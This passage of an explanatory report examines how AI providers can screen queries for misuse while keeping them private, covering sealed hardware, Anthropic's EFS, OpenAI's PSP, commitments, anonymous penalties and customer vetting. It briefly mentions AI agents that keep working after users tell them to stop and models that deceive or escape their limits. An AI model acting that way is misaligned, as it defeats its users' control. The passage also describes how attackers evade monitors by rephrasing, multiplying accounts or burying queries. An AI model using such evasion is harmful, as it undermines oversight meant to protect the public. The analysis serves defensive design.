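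Physical attacks are harder to dismiss here than in most of computer security, because the host, which the bank wants to keep out, owns the building. Someone with access to the machine can attach equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defence of the technology on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, responds to two such attacks on Intel and AMD chips by noting that the makers never promised protection against physical access. That is a fair defence of the chip makers, but it does little to reassure a bank whose threat model includes the host.

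The memory on Nvidia's H100 is also unencrypted. Meta argues that this is hard to exploit because the memory sits inside the same package as the processor and moves data very fast. It makes a similar argument about the unencrypted links between processors, adding that nobody currently sells equipment that can read them. Both arguments are weaker against attackers with larger budgets.

The most damaging result of a hardware attack would be a stolen signing key. An American Civil Liberties Union article about Meta's system warns that someone who extracted a key from a chip could set up a false server that passed attestation. Meta now publishes a list of the chips it has authorized, which makes a key stolen from someone else's chip useless but does not help if the key comes from one of Meta's own machines.

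These attacks threaten the bank more than they threaten the host's screen. A user trying to get a dangerous query answered normally has no physical access to the host's machines, so has to look for a software flaw like the one NEAR AI had.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also warned in a 2025 position paper that confidential computing, the industry's name for this use of TEEs, is not enough by itself to secure a whole system.

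### Critics and defenders

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, objects to relying on TEEs for private messages. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps give a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service cannot read its contents. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device, but question whether TEEs solve the problem that arises when the AI has to run on a company's servers instead.

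The ACLU article *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* is blunter, calling the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It recommends that people who want AI in their chats run it on their own computers.

For the bank, that advice would mean giving up the most capable models, because their developers do not release the weights. It would also remove the screen, because a model on the bank's own computers has no outside host to check queries, and a criminal can run the same model just as privately. The critics are mostly concerned with personal messages, where losing the most capable models matters less, because summarizing a family chat does not require one.

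Defenders of TEEs compare them with the arrangements people actually use, such as a promise not to keep logs. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay on confidential AI, argues that private conversations with AI need a credible technical basis as well as promises. It gives the example of a person with a worrying symptom who may never ask about it if someone else might read the question. The Flashbots post points out that the messaging app Signal already uses TEEs to find which of a user's contacts have accounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* finds the case for using TEEs to monitor AI compelling, while taking their security problems seriously.

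Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right. The flaws it found were in how Meta had built and deployed the system, and were not fundamental to TEEs. This view seems the most persuasive for the bank's purposes. A TEE makes it much harder for a curious employee or an ordinary intruder to read the query, but a bank that fears a determined attack by the host, or by a government that can compel the host, should not rely on a TEE alone.

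Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, objects to the screening itself. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports that Marlinspike describes current practice as scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. A sealed classifier could remove the need for reviewers, but it would still score every query. Marlinspike would rather have developers monitor the AI than its users, by training narrow models that each detect one bad tendency in the general models. That could catch a model that deceives people or breaks out of its limits. It would do less to stop an intruder who sends the bank's stolen code to a model without such tendencies.

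## What Anthropic and OpenAI built in 2026

The systems that Anthropic and OpenAI offered to banks and other businesses in 2026 screen queries in plain text, so they need far less computing than encrypted inference and can look for patterns across weeks of traffic. Most of them protect the text by limiting who can open the stored copy. OpenAI's newest product, still in testing, also seals off the hardware that runs the model.

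### From a 30-day rule to sealed hardware

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day the company designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models". According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the label applies to models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. The rule applies on every cloud platform that sells the models. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new models, but they could do so in one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest.

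On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across related queries while keeping the promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data log requirement.

Anthropic partly reversed its June rule on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage. Enterprises must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, according to The Stack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

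EFS was not ready in September, so in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic cannot compare queries it has already discarded, so for these customers it has temporarily accepted the gap that its rule was meant to close. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported on November 25 that EFS had reached public beta.

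The same day, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference, which runs the model on sealed hardware, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Private Inference and PSP make up Private Intelligence, a privacy package for businesses that OpenAI had introduced on September 29. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes Private Inference as an alpha version with no published price.

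### Why the monitor has to remember something

Both companies say they need to compare queries because serious misuse may not be visible in any single query. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop. In that case the model, not the user, is at fault, so the customer has as much reason as OpenAI to want the monitoring.

A monitor that examines an account's hundredth query can connect it with the previous 99 only if some record of them still exists. It could keep a risk score for each query instead of the full text, and so spot an account that sent 40 suspicious queries in a night. Scores would not expose the museum thief, whose questions would each score close to zero. The monitor could instead keep embeddings and notice hundreds of nearly identical prompts, but embeddings reveal a good deal about what the text meant.

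With any summary, the developer also has to decide in advance which details matter. If researchers later discover a new kind of attack, the monitor needs the original text to search past traffic for it properly.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports similar comments from Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research. Gogia saw the dispute in August as being about where the evidence should be. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only an alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

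If the bank sent 10,000 queries a day and each contained 200 kilobytes of code, 30 days of queries would take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Reading the queries could cost more than storing them. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage, for reading and writing, and for data that leaves its network. If the monitor reread all 30 days of queries once a day, it would read 1.8 terabytes a month.

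An attack that uses several customers' accounts is harder to detect. When each customer's records are stored separately, the monitor can link two customers' records only by reading both and carrying some information from one to the other. Both companies say they want to find patterns across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the monitor compares one customer's records with another's.

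### The path of a query

The banks that advised Anthropic needed to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, the head of their group, on these questions.

Under the 30-day rule, a query sent directly to Anthropic goes through live classifiers and the model. Anthropic stores the prompt and the response, and automated systems then examine them. By default no employee can open the stored text, but if the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it. Anthropic says that it logs every access and that the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

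With EFS, the live classifiers and the model still read the query in plain text. The record then goes to the bank's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the bank's staff for review.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS. A bank that wants no Anthropic employee to review its text therefore has to choose fully automated review, even if it moves the records to its own storage.

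PSP now comes in two forms. Under "ZDR with PSP", the text stays in storage that the customer controls. Under "Private Retention with PSP", OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews it unless required by law. OpenAI reserves the right to move a particular customer to Private Retention, after written notice, by making a model ineligible for ZDR. It may then keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

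In both forms of PSP, automated systems look for patterns across related queries. In the design OpenAI described in August, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Private Inference covers the earlier stage when the model processes the query, and PSP handles safety review.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | PSP | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
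| Status in early December 2026 | Default for Fable and Mythos models | Public beta | Option for approved customers | Alpha test |
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company selling the model | Customer's cloud account | Customer's storage, or encrypted with OpenAI | Covers processing, not storage |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer, if it chooses | Customer, in the August design | Sealed hardware, while the model runs |
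| What reads the text | Model, live classifiers, automated monitor | Model, live classifiers, automated monitor | Model, live classifiers, automated monitor | Model inside sealed hardware |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Left to PSP |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer's staff, with fully automated review | Customer's staff | Left to PSP |
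| Exceptions | Anthropic may keep flagged or legally required text longer | None in the announcement | OpenAI keeps images flagged as child abuse material, and can withdraw ZDR from a customer | Terms not final |

The exception for images applies even to customers with ZDR. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material as they arrive, and keeps any flagged image for a person to review. OpenAI says the law requires it and other frontier developers to report such material.

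Even under ZDR, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate numbers computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, to avoid repeating work. Some of its interfaces, including the one for agents, are not eligible for ZDR. A bank that uses them needs to read the documentation for each feature rather than rely on the policy's name.

### When another company runs the model

The 30-day rule still applies on cloud marketplaces, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily hold the text. Amazon keeps the records from Amazon Bedrock, and Google keeps those from its Agent Platform. Anthropic handles records from Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, as it does those of customers who buy directly. Microsoft's customers set retention for each Azure subscription, so a company with ZDR has to create another subscription to use the new models.

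EFS offers equivalent controls on all three clouds, with the records in the customer's own cloud account. If the bank uses Claude through Bedrock and keeps its records in Amazon's storage service, Amazon both runs the model and stores the text, so the bank's control of the account protects the text less than it may appear to. The bank would get more separation by storing its records with a company that does not also run the model.

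Amazon keeps developers out of the accounts where it runs their models, so Anthropic normally can't see what Bedrock customers ask. Anthropic designed EFS to work the same way on a partner's cloud as on its own platform. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say whether Amazon will run the detection software or let Anthropic's systems read the bank's records from outside. If Anthropic's systems read them, EFS, a privacy feature, would give Anthropic automated access to text that Bedrock had previously kept from it.

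Software companies that build products on Claude add another layer between Anthropic and the user. Cognition, which makes AI programming agents, says in Anthropic's announcement that its customers' data and identities will never leave Cognition. This benefits those customers, but Anthropic may not recognise when the same attacker uses two different products.

### Hidden from staff but readable by software

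In the cryptographic ideal, the host's machines cannot read the query. EFS and PSP offer a weaker guarantee that the provider's employees cannot read it, although the provider's software does. This is an improvement for a bank worried about a curious reviewer, but it gives less protection against an intruder who takes over the software or an employee with enough authority to change it.

A bank that controls its own encryption keys can refuse to decrypt its records for anyone else, and it can cut off access if it loses confidence in the provider. But the monitor needs plain text to work, so the bank has to grant it access routinely. The bank's audit log will show that the monitor opened the records, but not what it did with them.

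Customer-controlled storage also protects the text only after the model has processed it. Before that, the query is readable on the provider's machines. OpenAI's exception for images shows this, because software that can save a flagged image could save any other part of a query. ZDR depends on the company having written its software to discard the rest. Private Inference is meant to protect the query while it is readable, so a customer would need both Private Inference and PSP to protect the live query and the stored record.

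The provider knows that its live classifiers checked the same text that the model answered, because its own machines handled both. It is less sure of the stored records, because a dishonest customer might delete or alter some before the monitor reads them. A commitment would let the monitor detect any missing or altered record. When it served a query, the provider could keep a 32-byte hash of the exchange combined with a random number, and store that number only with the customer's copy. The hashes would reveal nothing about the text, and those for the bank's 300,000 queries a month would total less than 10 megabytes. Neither company's announcement mentions a check of this kind.

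#### What outsiders can check

The bank can confirm that its records are in its own account, check its cloud provider's logs to see who read them and when, and examine the alerts it receives. It has no comparable way to confirm that the provider kept no second copy, or that OpenAI received only a category and a severity. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) makes the same objection to ZDR in general.

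Gogia considered PSP entirely feasible and thought verifying it would be the hard part. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's claim that it can trace patterns without staff reading the text. OpenAI has since published a white paper on PSP, which lets experts look for mistakes in the design. A bank also needs an audit or an attestation to know that the running system follows that design.

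OpenAI says that Private Inference uses attested environments, so it should supply an attestation for the software that runs the model. The bank, or an auditor it trusts, would still have to inspect the code.

Neither announcement gives customers a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the monitors. Anthropic does not say how long its rolling window is, and OpenAI does not list its alert categories. Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers would study the details too, but the categories matter for privacy. If OpenAI received several severe cybersecurity alerts about a payments company in one afternoon, an employee could guess, without reading the queries, that the company had found a serious flaw.

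### When the customer reviews its own flags

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is also a victim. Suppose an intruder steals a bank employee's credentials at night and uses them to ask for an exploit. The provider sees only a valid account and a question that a security tester might ask. The bank can check whether the employee was working, which computer sent the query and whether anyone had approved a security test. It can then cancel the credentials within minutes.

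The bank is also well placed to deal with a rogue employee, because it knows each employee's job and has lawyers and managers who can act on a confirmed case. Large companies already monitor their staff for this kind of risk, and Anthropic's customers wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

All of this requires staff who can investigate an alert. Gogia remarked that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer, and that PSP is not a forensic record. A large bank already has a security department, but a small company may receive an alert about its own programmer and have nobody qualified to judge it.

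The arrangement fails when the customer is the attacker. A criminal group that has set up a software company would receive the flags about its own queries and could dismiss them. The group could also learn from a detailed alert which queries had been flagged, then rephrase them and try again. Apple's photo-matching design avoided this problem by hiding matches from the phone. But a provider that hides alerts from its customers loses the help of the honest ones.

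OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert even if the customer ignores it, and can use this information to decide whether to enforce its rules. It also has a setting called Safety Retention, for investigating or preventing severe risks, which lets it withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a specific customer for certain models. OpenAI can then keep any content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

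Safety Retention is limited as an investigative tool because OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing before applying it. A guilty customer can stop, or move to another provider, before anyone at OpenAI reads a query. The setting also does not give OpenAI the earlier text, which the customer holds. It is more useful when a customer's alerts look suspicious but may be innocent, as with a company that tests other firms' security. That company can keep using the model if it accepts review.

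Anthropic's answer is less complete. During the temporary ZDR arrangement, its live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. The EFS announcement says the customer's staff handle the flags, but it does not say whether Anthropic receives a copy or what Anthropic does if a customer keeps dismissing correct flags.

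Both companies also choose which customers get these terms. OpenAI requires prior approval for ZDR and makes approved customers responsible for their users' conduct. Anthropic offers its temporary arrangement only to eligible organizations. Selecting customers is probably the most important protection against dishonest ones, since a regulated bank is much less likely than an anonymous new company to be a front for an attacker. It also excludes many people with good reasons for privacy. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that OpenAI's ZDR terms do not cover any consumer version of ChatGPT, even paid ones.

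Approving a company provides little assurance about the employee who opens its alerts. If a member of the bank's security team is misusing the model, the alert may go to that person or to a close colleague. The bank can reduce this risk by also sending each alert to a separate department, such as internal audit.

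## Acting on a flag without seeing the query

If the screen flags the bank's question about its payment software, the host knows which account sent it, when it arrived and what the verdict was. It may also have a category, a severity and a commitment to the text. But it can't read the question to see whether the flag is a mistake, so it has to act on much weaker evidence than a host that keeps plain text.

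### What each response requires

The host can refuse to answer based on the verdict alone. If the verdict is a false alarm, an honest user loses one answer and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

The host can also make an account wait after each flag. In the earlier example, an attacker whose rephrasings each had a 5% chance of passing needed 45 attempts for a 90% chance of success. With an hour's wait after every flag, those attempts would take almost two days, while a user flagged once by mistake would lose an hour. The host needs to know that the attempts came from one account, but it doesn't need to read them.

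Counting strikes is riskier because false alarms add up. If a screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries, someone who sends 1,000 a month will get one false flag a month on average. If the errors are independent, about 8% of such users will get three or more in a month and be banned under a three-strikes rule. A bank that sends 10,000 queries a day would typically reach three strikes within hours. The host should therefore compare the share of an account's queries that the screen flags with the share for similar customers. However, this lets an attacker with access to a busy account hide a few dangerous queries among thousands of harmless ones.

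OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any earlier violations among the factors that determine a penalty, which can range from a warning to loss of access. A host can estimate both factors from a series of alerts without seeing any text, but it can't determine context this way. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with threats of violence, says the company also reviews context because automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent.

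The host should have more than a verdict before suspending a bank's account, because suspension could stop work across the company. The exception is stolen credentials, where the host can immediately block the affected employee's access and leave the bank to check whether the employee sent the query. In most other cases, the host will need to ask the user to disclose the query's text.

### How a user can prove which text was flagged

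A disclosed text is useful only if the host can tell that it is the one the screen flagged. Otherwise an attacker could answer every request for disclosure with a harmless text. Facebook solved a similar problem in its Messenger app with message franking, which lets people report abusive messages that Facebook can't read.

1. The sender's phone picks a random key and uses it to compute a commitment to the message. It encrypts the message and the random key for the recipient.
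2. Facebook receives the encrypted message and the commitment. It uses a secret key of its own to stamp the commitment with the sender, the recipient and the time, then forwards everything.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that it matches the commitment. If it doesn't, the phone rejects the message.
4. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook the message, the random key, the commitment and the stamp. Facebook recomputes the commitment and the stamp to check them.

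The sender can't deny having sent the message, and the recipient can't invent one. In 2017, Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart were the first to formalize the encryption this requires.

An AI host could adapt the method for appeals. The user sends a commitment *c* = H(*q*, *r*) with the encrypted query. Sealed software, or a proof, confirms that *c* matches the query the model reads. This replaces the check by the recipient's phone. The host then signs a receipt containing *c*, the account, the time, the verdict and the version of the classifier. To appeal, the user sends *q* and *r*, and the host checks that they hash to *c*. If the screen flagged the model's response, the software must also have committed to the response.

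The receipt also protects the user, because the host can't later claim that the screen gave a different verdict or used another version of the classifier. A reviewer can rerun the version on the receipt on the disclosed text, which would expose a made-up flag.

The user must not be able to open the commitment in two ways. In *Fast Message Franking*, Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) broke Facebook's method for images and videos, which relied on a fast standard cipher because the known secure alternatives were slower. A malicious sender could send an offensive image that the recipient couldn't report. The attack used a ciphertext that decrypts to different images under different keys, the same weakness that affected proofs about web traffic. An AI user with such a ciphertext could have the model answer one query and then disclose the other on appeal. A separate hash of the query prevents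 this.

The person who reports a Messenger message is usually its victim and wants Facebook to see it, whereas the person who holds the text in an AI appeal is the suspect. An honest user has a reason to disclose the text but may also have a duty to keep it confidential.

The bank could limit the damage by disclosing only part of the query. Its software could divide the 200 kilobytes of code into 1,024 pieces of about 200 bytes, each with its own random number, and combine them in a tree of hashes. To disclose one piece, the bank would send the piece, its random number and ten other hashes, which add up to 320 bytes. The host could confirm that the piece belonged to the flagged query without seeing the rest. The bank might choose a misleadingly innocent piece, so the alert should list the pieces that raised the classifier's score the most. The bank could also show the whole text to an independent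 reviewer, who would tell the host only a conclusion.

Even full disclosure of the query doesn't prove what the user intended. The bank's question will still look like a criminal's, but a reviewer who has read it can ask for relevant evidence, such as proof that the bank owns the software.

### When the user declines

In the Private Safety Processing design that OpenAI described in August, customers investigate alerts in their own systems and can share the content if they want to appeal. The announcement doesn't describe what happens to customers who decline to share it.

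Refusing to disclose a flagged query is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose that every attacker refuses and that honest users refuse 10% of the time, for example because the text is legally privileged. In the earlier example of a billion queries, users would refuse to disclose 950 harmful queries and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of these undisclosed queries would be harmful, although that is ten times the proportion among all flagged queries.

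It therefore makes sense to refuse the query and keep the flag on the account's record, but not to ban the user. If refusals accumulate, the host could withdraw the most dangerous capabilities or continue the service only if it can store and review future queries.

The commitment may still be useful later. If the police seize a suspect's computer and find both *q* and *r*, they can compare their hash with the host's records and show that the account sent that query. A careful criminal would delete *r*, which would make the commitment useless. The host could require customers to keep their texts and random numbers for 30 days and treat a missing record more seriously than a refusal to share one.

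### Penalties for anonymous users

Strikes and waiting periods require the host to know which queries came from the same account. Some private systems, such as Google's sealed servers, are designed to prevent this.

*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a way to penalize users without identifying them. The method is designed for forums and for sites such as Wikipedia, where moderators may decide to punish someone hours after an anonymous edit. It could also be applied to AI queries.

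1. The user's computer keeps a record of the user's reputation, recent activity and any ban. A public list holds only a commitment to this record.
2. To send a query, the computer updates the record and commits to the new version. It proves in zero knowledge that the new version follows correctly from one on the list, that the user is in good standing, and that it has recently checked for penalties.
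3. The computer reveals a random serial number from the old version, so that the user can't go back to that version to escape a penalty.
4. It gives the host a random ticket for the query and keeps a copy in the record.
5. If the screen flags the query, the host publishes the ticket with a penalty, such as the loss of three reputation points.
6. The user's computer regularly looks for its own tickets among those the host has published. It has to apply any penalty it finds, because it can't make a valid proof for a later query otherwise.

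The host never learns who lost the points and can't tell which queries came from the same person. It needs only a ticket and a verdict to penalize a user, so the method suits hidden queries. The rules can also be quite detailed. In one example, users with a good reputation may make ten edits a day and everyone else only one.

Proving good standing and checking one ticket usually took less than a second on an eight-core desktop computer. The server verified each proof in about 3 milliseconds. Shih and colleagues suggest that tickets for Wikipedia could expire after a day, since editors make 90% of their reversals within five hours. A host that looks for misuse over 30 days would need tickets that last as long. Someone who sent 100 queries a day would then have 3,000 open tickets, and at the speeds measured for small batches, checking them all would take 12 to 17 minutes. The computer could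 do this overnight. But longer-lasting tickets also reduce privacy, because anyone who seized the computer could use the open tickets to identify the user's queries.

A host that can't link queries also can't compare them. It could ban someone after several flags, but it would miss the museum thief, whose questions each look harmless.

#### Deposits

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a way to pay for AI services anonymously. A user deposits money once, then spends it on queries that the provider can't link to the user or to each other. In one of their examples, a deposit of $100 in a digital currency pays for 500 queries.

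Each query uses a numbered ticket, and anyone who uses the same ticket twice reveals their secret key. This relies on Shamir's secret sharing, which in the earlier example hid the number 42 in the line 42 + 17*x*. Here 42 is the user's key, the ticket determines the line, and *x* is a hash of the query. If the first query hashes to 1, the user sends 59. If the user uses the same ticket again for a query that hashes to 2, they have to send 76, and the provider can use the two points to recover 42 and claim the deposit.

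This catches double spending because the offence can be proved mathematically. Identifying misuse takes judgement, so Crapis and Buterin handle it with a second deposit, which the provider can destroy but not keep. The provider therefore can't profit from false accusations. Each penalty appears in a public record, along with any evidence the provider chooses to post, so outsiders can see how often the provider punishes users.

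Their provider reads the prompts. If queries were hidden, the provider could instead post a signed verdict from sealed hardware, along with the commitment to the query's text. The user could then clear their name by opening the commitment, but doing so in public would reveal the query to everyone. With a $100 deposit and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, false alarms would also cost an honest user an average of 10 cents per query. Losing the $100 would be a minor expense for someone planning a large theft.

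Anonymous payment also doesn't guarantee anonymity. In the discussion of the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that a provider might link a user's queries by their timing and the length of the answers. Selling answers in a few fixed sizes would reduce the problem, but the engineer estimated that unused capacity would add 20% to 40% to the cost.

#### New accounts

None of these penalties work if a banned user can open another account. With three strikes per account, someone with 15 accounts gets the 45 attempts that gave the earlier attacker a 90% chance of success. OpenAI tries to prevent this by banning a user's other accounts and looking for new ones, which it couldn't do if its users were anonymous.

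Shih and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to check each person's identity once and issue a single anonymous credential. The host would know that the person had joined but not which queries they sent, and a ban would last because the person couldn't get a second credential. The other is to restrict new accounts until they have built a good record. This avoids identity checks, but a patient attacker can prepare dozens of accounts by asking harmless questions for a month.

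### Who controls the rule

The host has to catch dishonest users, but users also have to worry about what the host is looking for, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no rules were enough to identify one query among a million. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) raise this concern about client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or computer searches for forbidden content and reports it.

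They mainly argue that a scanner built for one purpose can easily be used for another. A program that looks for images of child abuse will also find photographs of a protest leader if someone adds them to its list, and a software update can extend the search to text. Only policy prevents this, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a change to the list because it has to stay secret. A machine-learning classifier has a similar weakness, since someone could tamper with its training so that it also flags unrelated content.

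One precedent is Green Dam, a program that China required on all new personal computers in 2009. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Apple's promise to include only images that organizations in two countries had reported did not reassure Abelson and colleagues, who asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. They noted that Apple had given in to governments before, for instance when it removed from its Russian store a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They were also concerned that a scanner on every phone makes it cheap to search everyone. The average US wiretap, by contrast, cost $119,000 in 2020, which discourages the police from using many of them.

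The argument is weaker for AI queries in some respects. A scanner on a phone could search files the owner never meant to share, while an AI screen reads only what the user sends to the model and what the model produces or fetches. Most AI hosts already screen in plain text, so a private screen would reveal less than current practice.

But an AI screen is just as easy to redirect to other topics. If a government demands to know who has been asking about a protest, a host with an adjustable screen could start flagging those questions the next day, while a host that keeps no text and runs no screen has nothing to search.

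Defenders of private screening can offer several safeguards, which verify different things.

A published policy lets users object to what the host intends to flag, but doesn't show what the classifier does flag. If the host publishes the classifier itself, anyone can test it, including attackers. Attestation can then confirm that the sealed machines run the published version.

The host can record a fingerprint of every version of the classifier in a public log that it can't edit afterwards. The bank's software would refuse to send queries to a machine running an unlisted version. This prevents the host from secretly using a special classifier on one customer. However, the log doesn't show why the host changed the classifier. Retraining may alter millions of weights, whether the aim is to stop a new jailbreak or to find a journalist's sources.

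**Outside audit.** An auditor with access to a secret classifier can test it on political leaflets, news reports and merger documents. This would probably reveal a broad expansion of the rules, but it might not reveal a trigger tied to one company's name. Abelson and colleagues want qualified critics to have access to the training data as well, with legal protection if the material is illegal to possess. Few people could safely be given access to training data on biological weapons.

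**Alerts to the user.** Abelson and colleagues also argue that people should eventually learn what a scanner has flagged. Anthropic and OpenAI designed their new systems to send alerts to business customers. If a cybersecurity screen began flagging a bank's merger documents, the bank would see the unexpected alerts in its own records, without needing to understand the classifier. This is probably the most useful safeguard for a large company. It works only if the host has no second channel that bypasses the customer, so someone still has to inspect the code for one.

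These measures make it harder to change the rule in secret, but they can't stop a government from changing it openly. Abelson and colleagues conclude that if client-side scanning became widespread, people's only protection would be the law. A bank that dislikes a new rule can switch to another AI provider, unless the law imposes the same rule on every provider.

### Screening customers instead of queries

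A host can avoid some of these disputes by checking who the customer is and how much computing it uses, rather than what its queries mean. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of role for cloud companies and compares it to that of banks, which must verify their customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify certain facts about customers and cut off those that broke the rules.

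Much of this requires no confidential data. Cloud companies already have billing records and basic measurements of how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that companies can likely tell from these whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the work takes. Learning finer details, such as what data a model is being trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data, though sealed hardware might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

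The proposal concerns customers who rent enough hardware to develop or run frontier models. It doesn't cover services that sell access to a finished model, like the one the bank uses, although Heim and colleagues note that the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those. Their main example was Executive Order 14110, a US order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AI companies now do much of the vetting of people who use finished models.

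OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved customers fewer refusals on cybersecurity questions. Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security expertise and their planned work. The Blue tier covers tasks such as assessing vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and checking repairs. The Red tier covers advanced security testing and is open only to organizations, except for some individuals who already have access. The bank could probably ask under Blue whether its payment software has a flaw, but might need Red for a detailed account of how to exploit it.

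Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns on access for particular employees or projects. This limits the harm from a stolen password, since most of the bank's accounts would still have the standard safeguards. Customers may not resell access, and they may not test a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI can check that an applicant is a real security company, but if it can't see the queries, it has little way of knowing whether each system's owner has agreed to the test.

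Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, and they give investigators a name after an attack. They don't stop an employee who misuses a legitimate account or a thief with stolen credentials. Vetting keeps out many attackers but also shuts out some honest people. An independent researcher who finds flaws in hospital software may have as good a reason to use the Red tier as a bank, but can't currently apply for it.

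The host can see usage volume even when the text is encrypted, because it has to measure usage to bill for it. A sudden rise could expose someone trying hundreds of versions of a prompt or running automated attacks through a stolen account, but it won't expose a single dangerous question. The bank sends 10,000 queries a day of about 50,000 tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total, so an intruder's 500-token request for an exploit would make no noticeable difference.

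OpenAI screens queries even from customers it has vetted. Its GPT-6 Cyber model requires a separate approval on top of Red, and customers can use it only from internet addresses they have registered. A project with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing, so its queries still go through automated monitoring.
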